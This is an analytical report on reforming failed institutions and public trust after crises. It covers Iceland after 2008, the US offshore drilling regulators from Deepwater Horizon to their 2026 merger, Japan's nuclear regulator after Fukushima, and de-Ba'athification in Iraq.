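Trust fell before any of these reforms could have affected it. In Gallup's annual poll, the share of Icelanders who trusted parliament dropped from 42% in February 2008 to 13% a year later. By 2016, only 17% trusted parliament and 12% trusted the banks, according to Iceland Monitor's *One in ten trust Iceland's bank system* (2016). That year, 72% trusted the police and 92% trusted the coast guard. *Public Trust in Institutions in Pre- and Post-Crisis Iceland (I)* found that trust in the 15 institutions and offices it examined, apart from law enforcement and the presidency, had not returned to earlier levels nearly a decade after the crisis.

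These figures show that new leaders and a respected inquiry did not quickly restore general trust, but not whether trust would have been lower without them. The Commission may even have reduced trust, for good reason, by showing people how badly their institutions had performed. *Public Trust in Institutions in Pre- and Post-Crisis Iceland (II)* (Sigurgeirsdóttir and Johnsen, 2018) names later scandals among the main reasons for the slow recovery. Other events clearly matter too, since trust in the health system fell 14 points between two polls, long after the banks had failed.

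*Political trust in Iceland* (Vilhelmsdóttir, 2020) compared the sources of political trust in 2004, 2012 and 2016. The comparison can show whether people judged politicians differently after the crash, but it cannot isolate the effect of replacing a governor or excluding members of parliament from a council. Later surveys are hard to compare with the earlier ones. For example, the OECD (2024) found that 37% of women and 36% of men had high or moderately high trust in the national government, but it asked about a different institution and used a different scale.

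Gallup reports that confidence in banks across liberal democracies has returned to its highest pre-crash levels, even in the countries the crisis hit hardest. Those countries treated their regulators and bankers very differently, so time and the economic recovery probably account for much of the improvement.

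## Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon: one agency split in three

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The BP well beneath it leaked for 87 days and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, the largest marine spill in American history. Within a month the Interior Department, which manages federal lands and waters, announced that it would split its offshore drilling regulator into three bodies. Most of the staff moved to the new bodies, just as most British bank supervisors moved to their agency's successors in 2013. In 2026 the department merged two of the three bodies back together.

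### Three jobs in one agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and enforced safety and environmental rules offshore. Hogue (2010), in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*, distinguishes two problems that public debate about the agency often confused. A conflict of interest affects individuals, such as an inspector who hopes for a job with the company he inspects. A conflict of mission affects a whole organisation, such as an agency that can lease faster by reviewing environmental risks less carefully. Ethics rules may resolve conflicts of interest without resolving a conflict of mission.

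The MMS had conflicts of interest well before the spill. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and taken drugs and had sex with employees of energy firms, according to Newsday (2026). The worst of this involved an office near Denver that sold the oil that companies gave the government in place of cash royalties. Its staff did not inspect rigs. But in a second investigation, completed three weeks before the explosion, the inspector general found that inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts from companies.

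Evidence that the MMS's missions conflicted emerged after the spill. In September 2010 an Interior review board reported that environmental staff had complained of several managers changing or minimising findings about possible environmental damage to speed up drilling. The presidential commission on the spill blamed both the agency's competing missions and a chronic lack of resources. The head of the MMS had already resigned in May, after less than a year in the job.

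Before the spill, Congress had been considering the opposite reform, a House bill of September 2009 that would have combined nearly all of the MMS's work with onshore oil and gas leasing in a single office. The bill's sponsor, Nick Rahall, thought it inefficient for one agency to issue leases and another to collect the money, according to Hogue. In July 2010 the House passed an amended version of the bill that divided the work among three bodies.

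### The decision and the consultation

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the split on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. On 15 June he appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer and former inspector general of the Justice Department, to run the MMS, which was temporarily renamed. The revenue staff moved to a separate office on 1 October 2010. A year later the rest of the agency became two bureaus. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (the leasing bureau) handled leases and environmental reviews. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (the safety bureau) approved drilling permits, inspected rigs and punished violations.

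Government Executive's *Interior announces new structure for regulating deepwater drilling* reports a dispute over whether the staff had any say. In January 2011 a spokesman for Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, said employees in the Gulf had complained that nobody asked them how to reorganise the agency. Interior replied that it had surveyed all 1,700 employees and heard from more than 500 in interviews and small meetings. Issa's staff stood by the charge. Their investigators had visited the Gulf offices in mid-June 2010, and the employees had complained that nobody consulted them before 19 May.

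Both accounts can be true, because Salazar first decided to split the agency and the staff then helped to work out how. *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* (2011), Bromwich's testimony to Congress for the Interior Department, describes the "deep and continuing involvement" of career staff. His team had studied British and Norwegian regulators and discussed several possible structures with the agency's career managers. Existing staff therefore gave evidence, helped with the drafting and staffed the new bureaus. But a politician had already decided on the split, so anyone at the MMS who thought the agency mainly needed more or better engineers had lost the chance to argue for keeping it whole.

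Bromwich also wanted "new blood". He ran national searches for many senior posts, and a recruitment campaign for inspectors and engineers drew more than 500 applications in two weeks. A new rule barred inspectors from inspecting their former employers, and Gulf inspectors stepped aside from assignments more than 50 times between September 2010 and April 2011. Bromwich admitted the rule was difficult for offices in small towns where offshore companies were the main employers. In those towns, the agency could hardly have found experienced inspectors without industry ties.

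Advocacy groups cautiously welcomed the plan. Public Citizen called it "helpful", and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) described the separate safety bureau as a good first step. Randall Luthi, who had run the MMS until 2009 and now led an association of offshore companies, warned that permits from one agency would have to wait for environmental reviews by another. These comments are weak evidence of whether the wider public trusted the new bureaus.

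### What auditors found in 2016

*Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the two bureaus' work was still so closely connected that it depended on good coordination. Interior's database also lacked correction dates for about half of the violations recorded since 2000, so officials could not tell whether companies had fixed them. The auditors thought it was too early to judge the split.

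GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) was much more critical of the safety bureau. After more than two years of internal restructuring, the bureau still investigated accidents under MMS policies from 2009–2010 and a 2003 departmental manual. Reviews after the disaster had found that this guidance lacked detailed requirements for planning investigations, documenting evidence and checking quality. A new policy was late partly because headquarters and the regional offices disagreed about which incidents were serious enough to investigate.

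The bureau also had no way to combine the results of its investigations to spot trends. The MMS had set up a board for this purpose in 2009, but it produced no reports and stopped work after the disaster. Managers thought it was enough to collect and file the accident reports. In 2016 the written policy still assigned the analysis to the defunct board.

Bromwich had created an investigations unit and staffed it with people from law enforcement. Industry representatives told GAO that the unit seemed more interested in crimes than in the causes of accidents. An internal evaluation in 2013 warned that companies might consult lawyers before answering the unit's questions, which would make it harder to learn what had gone wrong. Managers also disagreed about whether technical or investigative skills mattered more in leading major inquiries. The unit had joined five major inquiries since August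 2013, and all five took longer than the eight-month target. The outsiders brought independence, but the bureau had not worked out how to combine their skills with those of its engineers.

GAO found that the bureau had no criteria for choosing between warnings, fines and its other enforcement powers. The bureau acknowledged in its own planning documents that this made its decisions inconsistent and left companies unsure what to expect. In 2012 it had paid a consultant who recommended, among other things, that it adopt a comprehensive enforcement strategy. The following year it paid the same consultant to draft standard enforcement documents. It did not act on the advice or use the documents.

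The bureau had also undone one of the clearest reforms of 2011. Interior had made environmental staff in the field report to a division chief at headquarters instead of their regional directors, to protect them from managers who wanted quick approvals. The bureau's deputy director reversed this in a February 2015 memorandum. Bureau leaders told GAO they wanted the environmental programme to match their plans for investigations and enforcement, but GAO found no analysis of the risks. The division's chief said he did not know why the change had been made.

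Too few people were doing the environmental work. In the 2014 fiscal year the Gulf office aimed to check all of the companies' environmental paperwork but checked less than 33%. Its target for on-site checks was 10%, and it managed less than 1%. Eight of its 22 funded environmental posts were vacant because the deputy director had not authorised hiring. By the end of the 2015 fiscal year the bureau had accumulated $7.1 million in unspent environmental compliance money, almost as much as that year's appropriation of $8.3 million.

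### What had improved since

The clearest example of repairs is in spill preparedness. In a follow-up review, the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General found that the safety bureau had carried out six of the eight recommendations from a 2018 evaluation. Among other things, the bureau kept better records of its unannounced spill exercises.

The problems with enforcement lasted longer. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024) examined whether companies plugged old wells and removed old platforms on time. It described the bureau's citations and orders as "essentially warnings" and found that the bureau rarely went further. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* quotes the auditors, who also found that fines could take years and that the criteria for disqualifying an operator were unclear, a complaint similar to the one from 2016. GAO thought progress was so poor that Congress might need to step in.

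Even on spills, the improvement was partial. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) found that the rules for companies' spill response plans dated from 1997. The safety bureau had begun work on new ones soon after its creation in 2011, but by May 2026 its proposal, which drew on the lessons of Deepwater Horizon, had stalled within Interior. The bureau had met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years, and it was doing fewer oversight activities than in 2019. Officials blamed staff shortages, changed priorities and fewer plans to oversee.

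### Conflicting missions or a lack of means

Carrigan, who studied the MMS, blames its conflicting missions less than the reformers of 2010 did. In his view, the agency mainly lacked the resources and expertise to keep up as drilling moved into deeper water. Bromwich partly agreed. He told Congress that the MMS had lacked expertise in some areas of safety, and he objected when a House committee left out a $55 million increase in inspection fees.

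The 2016 audit is evidence against the idea that conflicting missions were the main problem. If they had been, the safety bureau should have enforced the rules noticeably better once it had no responsibility for leasing. Instead, it kept the old procedures and gave regional managers back their control over environmental staff. Separation may still have protected inspectors and permit engineers from pressure in ways the auditors did not measure.

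A shortage of expertise explains the audit's findings better than a shortage of money, because the bureau had funds for environmental work that it did not spend. GAO reported in 2012 that Interior struggled to hire, train and keep staff. In 2016 officials said that many environmental practices were unwritten and could be lost when experienced employees left. This is a strong reason to keep incumbents, but also a reason to make them write down what they know.

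Some faults had more to do with management and law. A bureau with plenty of engineers can still fail to agree on an enforcement policy, and even an independent bureau cannot impose fines larger than the law allows. Bromwich complained in 2011 that the maximum fine was $40,000 a day, when drilling could cost more than $1 million a day. The 2016 audit lists the same maximum.

None of these audits can settle the argument, because they mostly checked whether the bureaus had written procedures, met targets and corrected known weaknesses, and did not estimate how the split affected accidents. Interior also tightened its drilling rules in the same period, so even a fall in accidents would have been hard to attribute to the new structure. On the present evidence, separating the missions was not enough to produce a competent regulator, but it does not follow that combining them again would be safe.

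### The merger of 2026

On 3 April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would combine the leasing and safety bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration. In *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), the department promised better coordination, less duplication and an agency better suited to seabed minerals as well as oil. It also expected the merger to speed up permits, according to Newsday. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the agency on 10 July.

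The merger does not fully restore the MMS, because the revenue office stays separate.

| Task | Before May 2010 | From October 2011 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting revenue | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Leasing and environmental review | MMS | Leasing bureau | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Drilling permits, inspections and enforcement | MMS | Safety bureau | Marine Minerals Administration |

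Burgum's order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management and computer systems while working from the same locations. It adds that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to the companies rather than to how the MMS was organised. But a safety regulator's job is to catch companies' mistakes, so even if BP and its contractors caused the blowout, conflicting missions could also have weakened the agency supervising them. In 2011 the department had cited the presidential commission's findings in support of the split.

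The complaint about coordination is better supported. The safety bureau could not disqualify an operator itself and had to refer the case to the leasing bureau. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former head of offshore regulation at the MMS, asks whether coordination between the two had delayed action against unfit companies. Luthi's former association, the National Ocean Industries Association, welcomed the merger for much the same reason it had opposed the split in 2011. A formal agreement with deadlines for such cases might have helped without a merger, although the bureaus had relied on written agreements from the start.

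Opponents fear a return to the MMS. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* cites the presidential commission's finding that combining leasing with safety had created dangerous conflicts. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of the earlier system also warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight. In April, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) noted that Interior had given few details of how enforcement would stay independent of leasing. On 8 July four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that they asked whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development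 and safety.

Burgum could reverse the split because Salazar had made it by order. Salazar had asked Congress to write the new structure into law, but the 2010 House bill never passed the Senate. Japan, by contrast, used legislation in 2012 to separate its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. With a statute, a later Congress could still have merged the American bureaus, but only by a public vote.

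In *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks" during the merger. Less than four weeks after Burgum's order, the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). It is formally separate from the merger, and the first Trump administration also tried to loosen these rules. The proposal fits Carrigan's point that pressure from elected politicians can weaken safety regulation under any agency structure.

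The new agency also has more work and fewer people to do it. Saving Seafood (2026) reports that the two bureaus' combined staff had fallen from 1,500 under the Biden administration to about 1,000, while the new agency was taking on more oil leasing and the country's first offshore mining industry. In May 2026, GAO (2026) named oil and gas oversight and workforce planning as the two areas where Interior most needed to act on GAO's recommendations.

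The acting director, Matt Giacona, was due to leave on 4 September for Halliburton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton*. Halliburton had cemented BP's failed well in 2010. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026) reports that the agency had completed its first sale of a seabed mining lease by November. Burgum's order gives the director until April 2027 to settle who within the agency has authority over safety and environmental enforcement, and until July to report on improvements to inspections.

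## Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The next year Japan replaced its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which took most of its first staff from NISA. Unlike the American offshore bureaus, the NRA had its own statute. It also had stricter safety rules to enforce and a limit on where its staff could work next.

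### Four inquiries into one accident

*Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares four separate inquiries, set up by the cabinet, parliament, a private think tank and TEPCO. Each founder suspected the other inquiries of bias. For example, opposition parties feared that the cabinet's inquiry would mainly blame earlier governments, so they pressed for one that answered to parliament.

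A panel of 30 members of parliament chose ten outside experts for the parliamentary inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was a specialist in internal medicine. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* lists the members as two doctors, two scientists, two lawyers, a diplomat, a local resident, a businessperson and a journalist. None of them worked for a power company or a nuclear regulator, but some had strong opinions about nuclear power or inside knowledge of the industry. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi had warned for years that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. The journalist, Mitsuhiko Tanaka, had helped to design a reactor vessel for Fukushima Daiichi before he became a critic of the industry.

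NAIIC interviewed 1,167 people and opened all 19 meetings to the public. The Japan Times' *Japan's man-made nuclear fiasco* (2012) called this openness unprecedented and "most welcome". NAIIC could also ask parliament to use its investigative powers. It had to demand documents from NISA after the agency failed to answer several requests. The private inquiry had no such powers, and TEPCO's top executives refused to speak to it.

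TEPCO assigned its own inquiry to eight employees led by an executive vice president, and appointed seven outsiders to check their work. According to Lukner and Sakaki, the outsiders' chairman attended none of the hearings and admitted that his panel "had no authority". The report avoided blaming TEPCO. After a public outcry, TEPCO disowned many of the report's conclusions about responsibility in late 2012 and early 2013. The other three inquiries largely agreed that the plant had been unprepared and its regulators had been weak.

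The independent members may have been wrong about the engineering. NAIIC thought the earthquake might have damaged vital equipment in one reactor before the tsunami arrived, while the cabinet's inquiry and the private one thought this unlikely. The NRA investigated the question in 2014 and concluded that the tsunami caused the loss of emergency power.

### Why the inquiry called NISA captured

NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes how NISA let power companies decide how strictly it would regulate them. After Japan tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA told the companies to check their plants. TEPCO postponed its deadline from June 2009 to January 2016 on its own authority, and NISA accepted the delay. TEPCO had made none of the necessary reinforcements to the three reactors before they melted down.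 Both organisations had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power.

NISA did much the same with the risk of a long power failure. It told companies they did not need to plan for one, then asked them to write the justification. When regulators moved towards binding rules on severe accidents in 2010, the companies lobbied through their trade federation to delay the rules. NAIIC found that the companies wanted to avoid lawsuits and expensive changes to existing reactors.

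This evidence comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. NAIIC identified a specific public interest in being protected from a known danger, showed that NISA had failed to provide that protection, and documented deliberate lobbying by the industry. It is harder to say how much of the failure the companies caused. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power as national policy, so NISA had reasons to be lenient even without lobbying.

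NAIIC also blamed NISA's lack of expertise, which it thought had led to the capture. NISA therefore seems to have been both biased and ignorant, and more independence would help only with the bias.

The commission warned that "replacing people or changing the names of institutions will not solve the problems". Kurokawa added that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have acted the same way. If so, keeping NISA's staff mattered less than changing the conditions they worked under.

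### A new authority with the old staff

Parliament passed the law creating the NRA in June 2012, before NAIIC published its findings in July. The government had proposed an agency under the Environment Ministry, while the opposition wanted a commission that ministers could not overrule. The compromise attached the NRA to the ministry but let its five commissioners make decisions without ministerial supervision. Elected politicians therefore made the main design choices, and NAIIC's recommendations served mostly as a standard for judging them. NAIIC wanted the regulator to be independent of power companies, the ministries that promoted nuclear power, and politics, and it wanted parliament to make the final choice of commissioners.

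Yurman (2012), in *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*, reports that the first commissioners took office without parliament's approval. Parliament approved them only in February 2013. The chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had been vice chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which advises the government on nuclear policy. Toyoshi Fuketa came from a state nuclear research institute. The others were a seismologist, a specialist in nuclear medicine, and Kenzo Oshima, a former ambassador who had sat on NAIIC. None came directly from a power company, but Tanaka and Fuketa had close ties to the wider nuclear establishment.

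*Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki) describes two safeguards on appointments. Commissioners had to declare donations from nuclear organisations, and people who had worked for a nuclear business in the previous three years could not join the NRA. The paper describes the three-year bar as a rule for staff, but the government had written it as a guideline for choosing commissioners. The guideline proved weak even for commissioners, because a new government declined to apply it in 2014 when it appointed Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had recently been a director of an industry association.

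The commissioners in office since September 2025 are mostly academics and researchers, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Profile of Commissioners* (2025). Shinya Nagasaki worked for Shikoku Electric Power from 1989 to 1991 but then spent more than 30 years at universities. Tomoyuki Sugiyama came from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body that the NRA regulates because it runs reactors.

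Yurman put the NRA's initial staff at about 400 to 500, mostly from NISA. In 2014 the NRA also absorbed the organisation that had given NISA technical support. The NRA thus inherited much of its expertise as well as its administrators, and it would have struggled to find enough reactor specialists elsewhere in Japan.

Outsiders can see much more of what regulators do at the NRA than they could at its predecessor, NISA. The NRA's meetings are in principle open to the public, and it publishes its discussions with companies about pending decisions and streams its reactor reviews live. A NISA official could ask a company to supply the excuse for a weak rule without the public finding out, whereas an NRA official who did so in a review meeting would be on video.

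### The no-return rule

Japanese civil servants often spend their careers in one ministry, with temporary postings to other bodies. A METI official posted to a nuclear regulator and expecting to return would have a strong reason not to anger METI, even if nobody there gave an instruction. The no-return rule was meant to remove this incentive by stopping NRA staff from moving back to government bodies that promote nuclear power.

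NAIIC recommended applying the no-return rule "without exception", but the law already let officials transfer back during the first five years if their motivation or aptitude made it unavoidable. The rule also covered only organisations responsible for promoting nuclear power, so its application to jobs elsewhere in METI was open to dispute. It did not address the loyalties that officials brought with them. By 2022, former METI officials held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat.

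In 2015 two foreign advisers to the NRA said the rule made it harder to hire highly qualified staff, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. Officials who joined the NRA could no longer return to some of the most relevant jobs in a much larger ministry. The rule could therefore leave the NRA more independent but less competent.

The advisers also stressed the importance of independence, so they were not simply asking for a regulator friendlier to industry. The Japan Times reported that they feared a compulsory review after three years might lead to the NRA being moved into the Cabinet Office, closer to politicians. The NRA stayed under the Environment Ministry. Better pay and more senior technical posts might have made recruitment easier without again allowing staff to return to METI.

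### Restarts, delays and refusals

Nearly all of Japan's reactors were idle when the NRA's new safety rules took effect in July 2013. To restart, each had to meet current standards for earthquakes, tsunamis, severe accidents and terrorist attacks. Japan had not previously required companies to bring old reactors up to new standards, a process called backfitting.

By January 2017 the NRA had approved ten reactors and was still reviewing 16, some of which had waited more than three and a half years. Katsuta and Suzuki cite a newspaper's estimate that reactor owners' safety costs had reached about $33 billion by July 2016. The owners had decided to close six reactors instead of upgrading them. NISA had let TEPCO postpone its earthquake checks for years while the plant kept running, whereas delay under the NRA kept reactors shut and cost their owners money.

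The low number of operating reactors makes the NRA look stricter than it was. Only five of the ten reactors it had approved had restarted by January 2017, and a court had then stopped two of those five. Companies also sought the agreement of local governments, although the law did not require it. A reactor could therefore stay shut long after the NRA had approved it.

Refusals are better evidence, though there are few of them. In 2015 the NRA questioned whether the Japan Atomic Energy Agency was fit to operate Monju, an experimental reactor with a long record of safety failures, and at the end of 2016 the government decided to close it. In November 2024 the NRA refused to approve a commercial reactor, Tsuruga-2, for the first time, because its owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The review had lasted about nine years, partly because the company had rewritten geological data.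 By the end of 2025 the NRA had approved 18 reactors and refused one. These figures may make it look more lenient than it was, because companies had already scrapped many of the reactors least likely to pass.

Power companies complained that the reviews were slow and rigid. *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020) records criticism of the NRA as unpredictable and overly strict, and attributes much of the regulator's style to its chairman's personality. Katsuta and Suzuki blame the companies for the delays, which they say came from aiming for the lowest standard that would pass. Katsuta sat on one of the NRA's advisory committees, so this is not a neutral view, but the rewritten data at Tsuruga are consistent with it.

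Slow reviews can also mean that a regulator has too few capable people. In January 2016, a mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, told Japan to improve its inspections and the competence of the NRA's staff. The mission's leader complained that inspectors were not free to go anywhere in a plant whenever they wanted. At that point, the NRA was demanding about the designs companies submitted but had less power to check what happened inside their plants. Japan changed the law, and inspectors gained much freer access in 2020.

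### Did the NRA resist capture?

The Liberal Democratic Party returned to power in 2012 wanting to restart reactors quickly, yet only six were operating in 2020. *Nuclear Restart Politics* (Koppenborg 2021) argues that the "nuclear village", the alliance of the party, METI and the industry, still set the goals of nuclear policy. But the NRA and a rise in lawsuits by citizens had taken away much of its control over carrying them out.

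Koppenborg adds in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* that the NRA raised the companies' costs in two ways. Its technical standards required expensive equipment, and its emergency planning rules covered a wider area around each plant. As a result, more communities had to prepare for an accident, and more had reason to object to a restart.

In *Examining Regulatory Capture*, Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) disagree, calling the changes cosmetic and maintaining that the structures of capture survive. They point out that parliament had done little to supervise the NRA and that the lower house had called NAIIC's members to only one hearing. They also report that many international experts, whom they do not name, told Kurokawa that Japan's safety requirements were still below IAEA standards. Kurokawa had an interest in seeing NAIIC's recommendations adopted in full.

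The two sides are partly judging different things. Kurokawa and Ninomiya focus mainly on accountability to parliament and a culture that discourages dissent. A regulator can fall short on both and still impose costs the industry would not have chosen. Koppenborg has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether the power companies captured the regulator, because the NRA's decisions repeatedly went against the companies' interests.

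The evidence that the NRA is independent of METI is weaker. In 2022 the government wanted to let some reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time they had spent shut down. NRA officials discussed the plan privately with METI's energy agency before the commissioners took it up in public. In February 2023 the commissioners approved the necessary changes by four votes to one, with the geologist Akira Ishiwatari opposed. The vote does not prove capture, since the new system also required regular checks on old reactors. But the no-return rule and the policy of openness were supposed to make such private meetings less likely.

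Former NISA staff generally seem to have regulated power companies more strictly at the NRA, where they had new legal powers, commissioners who could overrule them, and public scrutiny. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, and the accident would probably have made any regulator more cautious for some years. But the shock alone may not have been enough, since the American offshore safety bureau kept many old procedures after its own disaster.

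### Two judgements in early 2026

The IAEA reviewed the NRA again from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and reported that it was highly independent. Japan received the full report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). On these missions, experienced regulators from other countries compare a national system with IAEA standards. The reviewers know what to look for, but they come at the government's invitation, and the IAEA's own purposes include promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy. A 2007 mission mistakenly judged NISA effectively independent of METI's energy agency less than four years before Fukushima, which is a good reason not to treat the new finding as conclusive.

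On the second day of the 2026 mission, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, published *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026). The statement objects to the NRA taking staff on secondment from the companies it regulates and from their subcontractors. Using government data, CNIC found that the number of people on loan from private employers had risen significantly since 2012. Some worked in research, but others worked in regional offices and in the departments that regulate and license reactors.

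CNIC acknowledges that secondees are not a particularly large share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. Government rules forbid secondees to handle work related to their own employer or to hold posts in which they might approve its applications. These limits prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an engineer from one power company could still work on a rule that affects every power company, or learn how the NRA assesses a competitor's reactor.

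The IAEA's finding and CNIC's facts are compatible, because a regulator can make its decisions free from outside orders while borrowing some of its staff from the industry. But borrowing staff fits badly with the no-return rule, which restricts officials' return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. A secondee from a power company is expected to go back to that company, so the concern about future careers that justified the rule applies at least as strongly to the secondee.

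The best defence of secondments is that the NRA needs people who know how reactors work in practice. Sugiyama, for example, joined the NRA on secondment from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency in 2014 and helped to review power reactors' defences against severe accidents. He then returned to the agency and became an NRA commissioner in 2022. The NRA could address much of CNIC's objection by confining company secondees to research and training. However, its licensing departments would then lose some practical knowledge, and reviewers there may need it most.

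On 14 January 2026 the NRA halted its review of two reactors at the Hamaoka plant after their owner, Chubu Electric Power, admitted falsifying data on earthquake resistance, according to the Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan's Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026). The NRA responded firmly, whereas NISA had tolerated TEPCO's delays. But a regulator that depends on a company's data needs people who can tell when the data are wrong, and independence from the company does not ensure that it has them.

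### Public trust

Public support for nuclear power fell sharply after the accident and did not recover quickly. In polls by the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization, the share of people who called nuclear power necessary fell from 49.1% in 2010 to 15.7% in 2011. In 2015, when the first reactors restarted under the NRA's rules, 47.9% wanted to abolish nuclear power gradually, 14.8% wanted to abolish it immediately, and 11.8% wanted to keep it at its earlier level or expand it.

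Katsuta and Suzuki concluded in 2017 that public trust had not returned, partly because people could not see the efforts to improve safety. But the polls they cite measured opinion of nuclear power, not of the NRA. Someone might trust the regulator and still want to close every reactor, or distrust it and accept restarts because electricity is expensive. Al-Ghamdi, Turkistani and colleagues, in *The policymaking process to restart Japanese nuclear power plants*, thought the NRA could help build political acceptance of restarts, given enough time, but would have to remain unbiased to keep its credibility with opponents of nuclear power. If they are right, a regulator that looks too close to the industry could hurt the industry by making restarts harder to accept.

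Political pressure for more nuclear power has grown. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi hopes to double nuclear output by 2040, according to E&E News' *As wars throttle gas, Japan is embracing nuclear*, and the war with Iran has made Japan's dependence on imported gas more worrying. In early 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first restart since the accident. The Technical University of Munich's *Dr. Florentine Koppenborg's article on Japan's nuclear revival* (2026) summarises an April article in which Koppenborg used coverage of this restart to argue that the government and foreign media were mistaking announcements for progress. Any idle reactor the government wants to restart still has to pass the NRA's review.

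## Dismissing officials after a regime falls: Iraq and central Europe

Britain and Japan kept most of the staff of their failed regulators. Exclusion went furthest in Iraq after 2003 and in parts of central Europe after 1989, where new governments dismissed officials for their ties to the old regime. Critics of the FSA accused its officials of doing their jobs badly, whereas critics of a dictatorship's officials accuse them of serving it and fear that they will help to restore it. A new regime may also have to replace people across the whole state at once, which leaves no neighbouring agency to lend experienced staff.

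### What Order No. 1 required

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Paul Bremer ran the occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority. His first order, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (16 May 2003), removed members of the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from their public jobs and banned them from future ones. It also removed full party members of any rank from the top three layers of management in every ministry, state company, university and hospital. A hospital director with a low party rank therefore had to leave, while a nurse with the same rank could stay.

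Neither test depended on what a person had done. Many Iraqis had joined the party for the money, because the state controlled most good jobs. *Lessons of the Iraqi De-Ba'athification Program for Iraq's Future* (Terrill, 2012), a study for the US Army War College, reports that a primary school teacher usually earned about $4 a month outside the party and $200 inside it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a smaller bonus, ten times a monthly salary of $5.

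Bremer expected the order to affect about 20,000 people, roughly 1% of the party. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad warned him that it would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists underground. The station chief and Jay Garner, the retired general Bremer was replacing, proposed removing only the top two ranks, about 6,000 people, but Bremer replied that he had his orders.

Estimates of how many people lost their jobs vary widely:

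- The RAND Corporation counted 10,000 departures in the first three months, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war.
- Most estimates that Terrill collected fall between 30,000 and 50,000.
- An Iraqi official put the upper limit at 100,000, in remarks that a blog translated as Informed Comment's *De-Baathification Statistics* (2005).

The official added that over 80% of those affected worked in education. *Iraq's De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others* (International Center for Transitional Justice, 2013) gives 16,149 dismissals at the Ministry of Education by June 2004. Together, those figures imply a total of only about 20,000. The official's limit may therefore include many people the order covered who kept their jobs or soon got them back.

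### The purge, the looting and the army

Schools and universities suffered the clearest losses. Terrill reports that officials used the order to immediately dismiss 1,700 university professors and staff. Bremer later complained that Iraqi politicians had also dismissed tens of thousands of schoolteachers who were only low-ranking party members. In the ministries, American officers lost some of their most competent Iraqi counterparts. Shia clerics and their supporters took over many local institutions in the south and in parts of Baghdad, often without knowing how to run them.

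ICTJ's *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013) attributes the collapse of many state functions to the purge. But much of the state had already stopped working when Bremer signed the order, because looters had been pillaging government buildings for more than three weeks. Bremer told the Iraq Inquiry that they had wholly or largely destroyed the headquarters of 21 of the 25 ministries in Baghdad (*Statement by Ambassador Bremer*, 2010). The Ministry of Finance would have struggled even if every manager had stayed, because it had room for only half of its civil servants at a time, so they worked in shifts for the next year.

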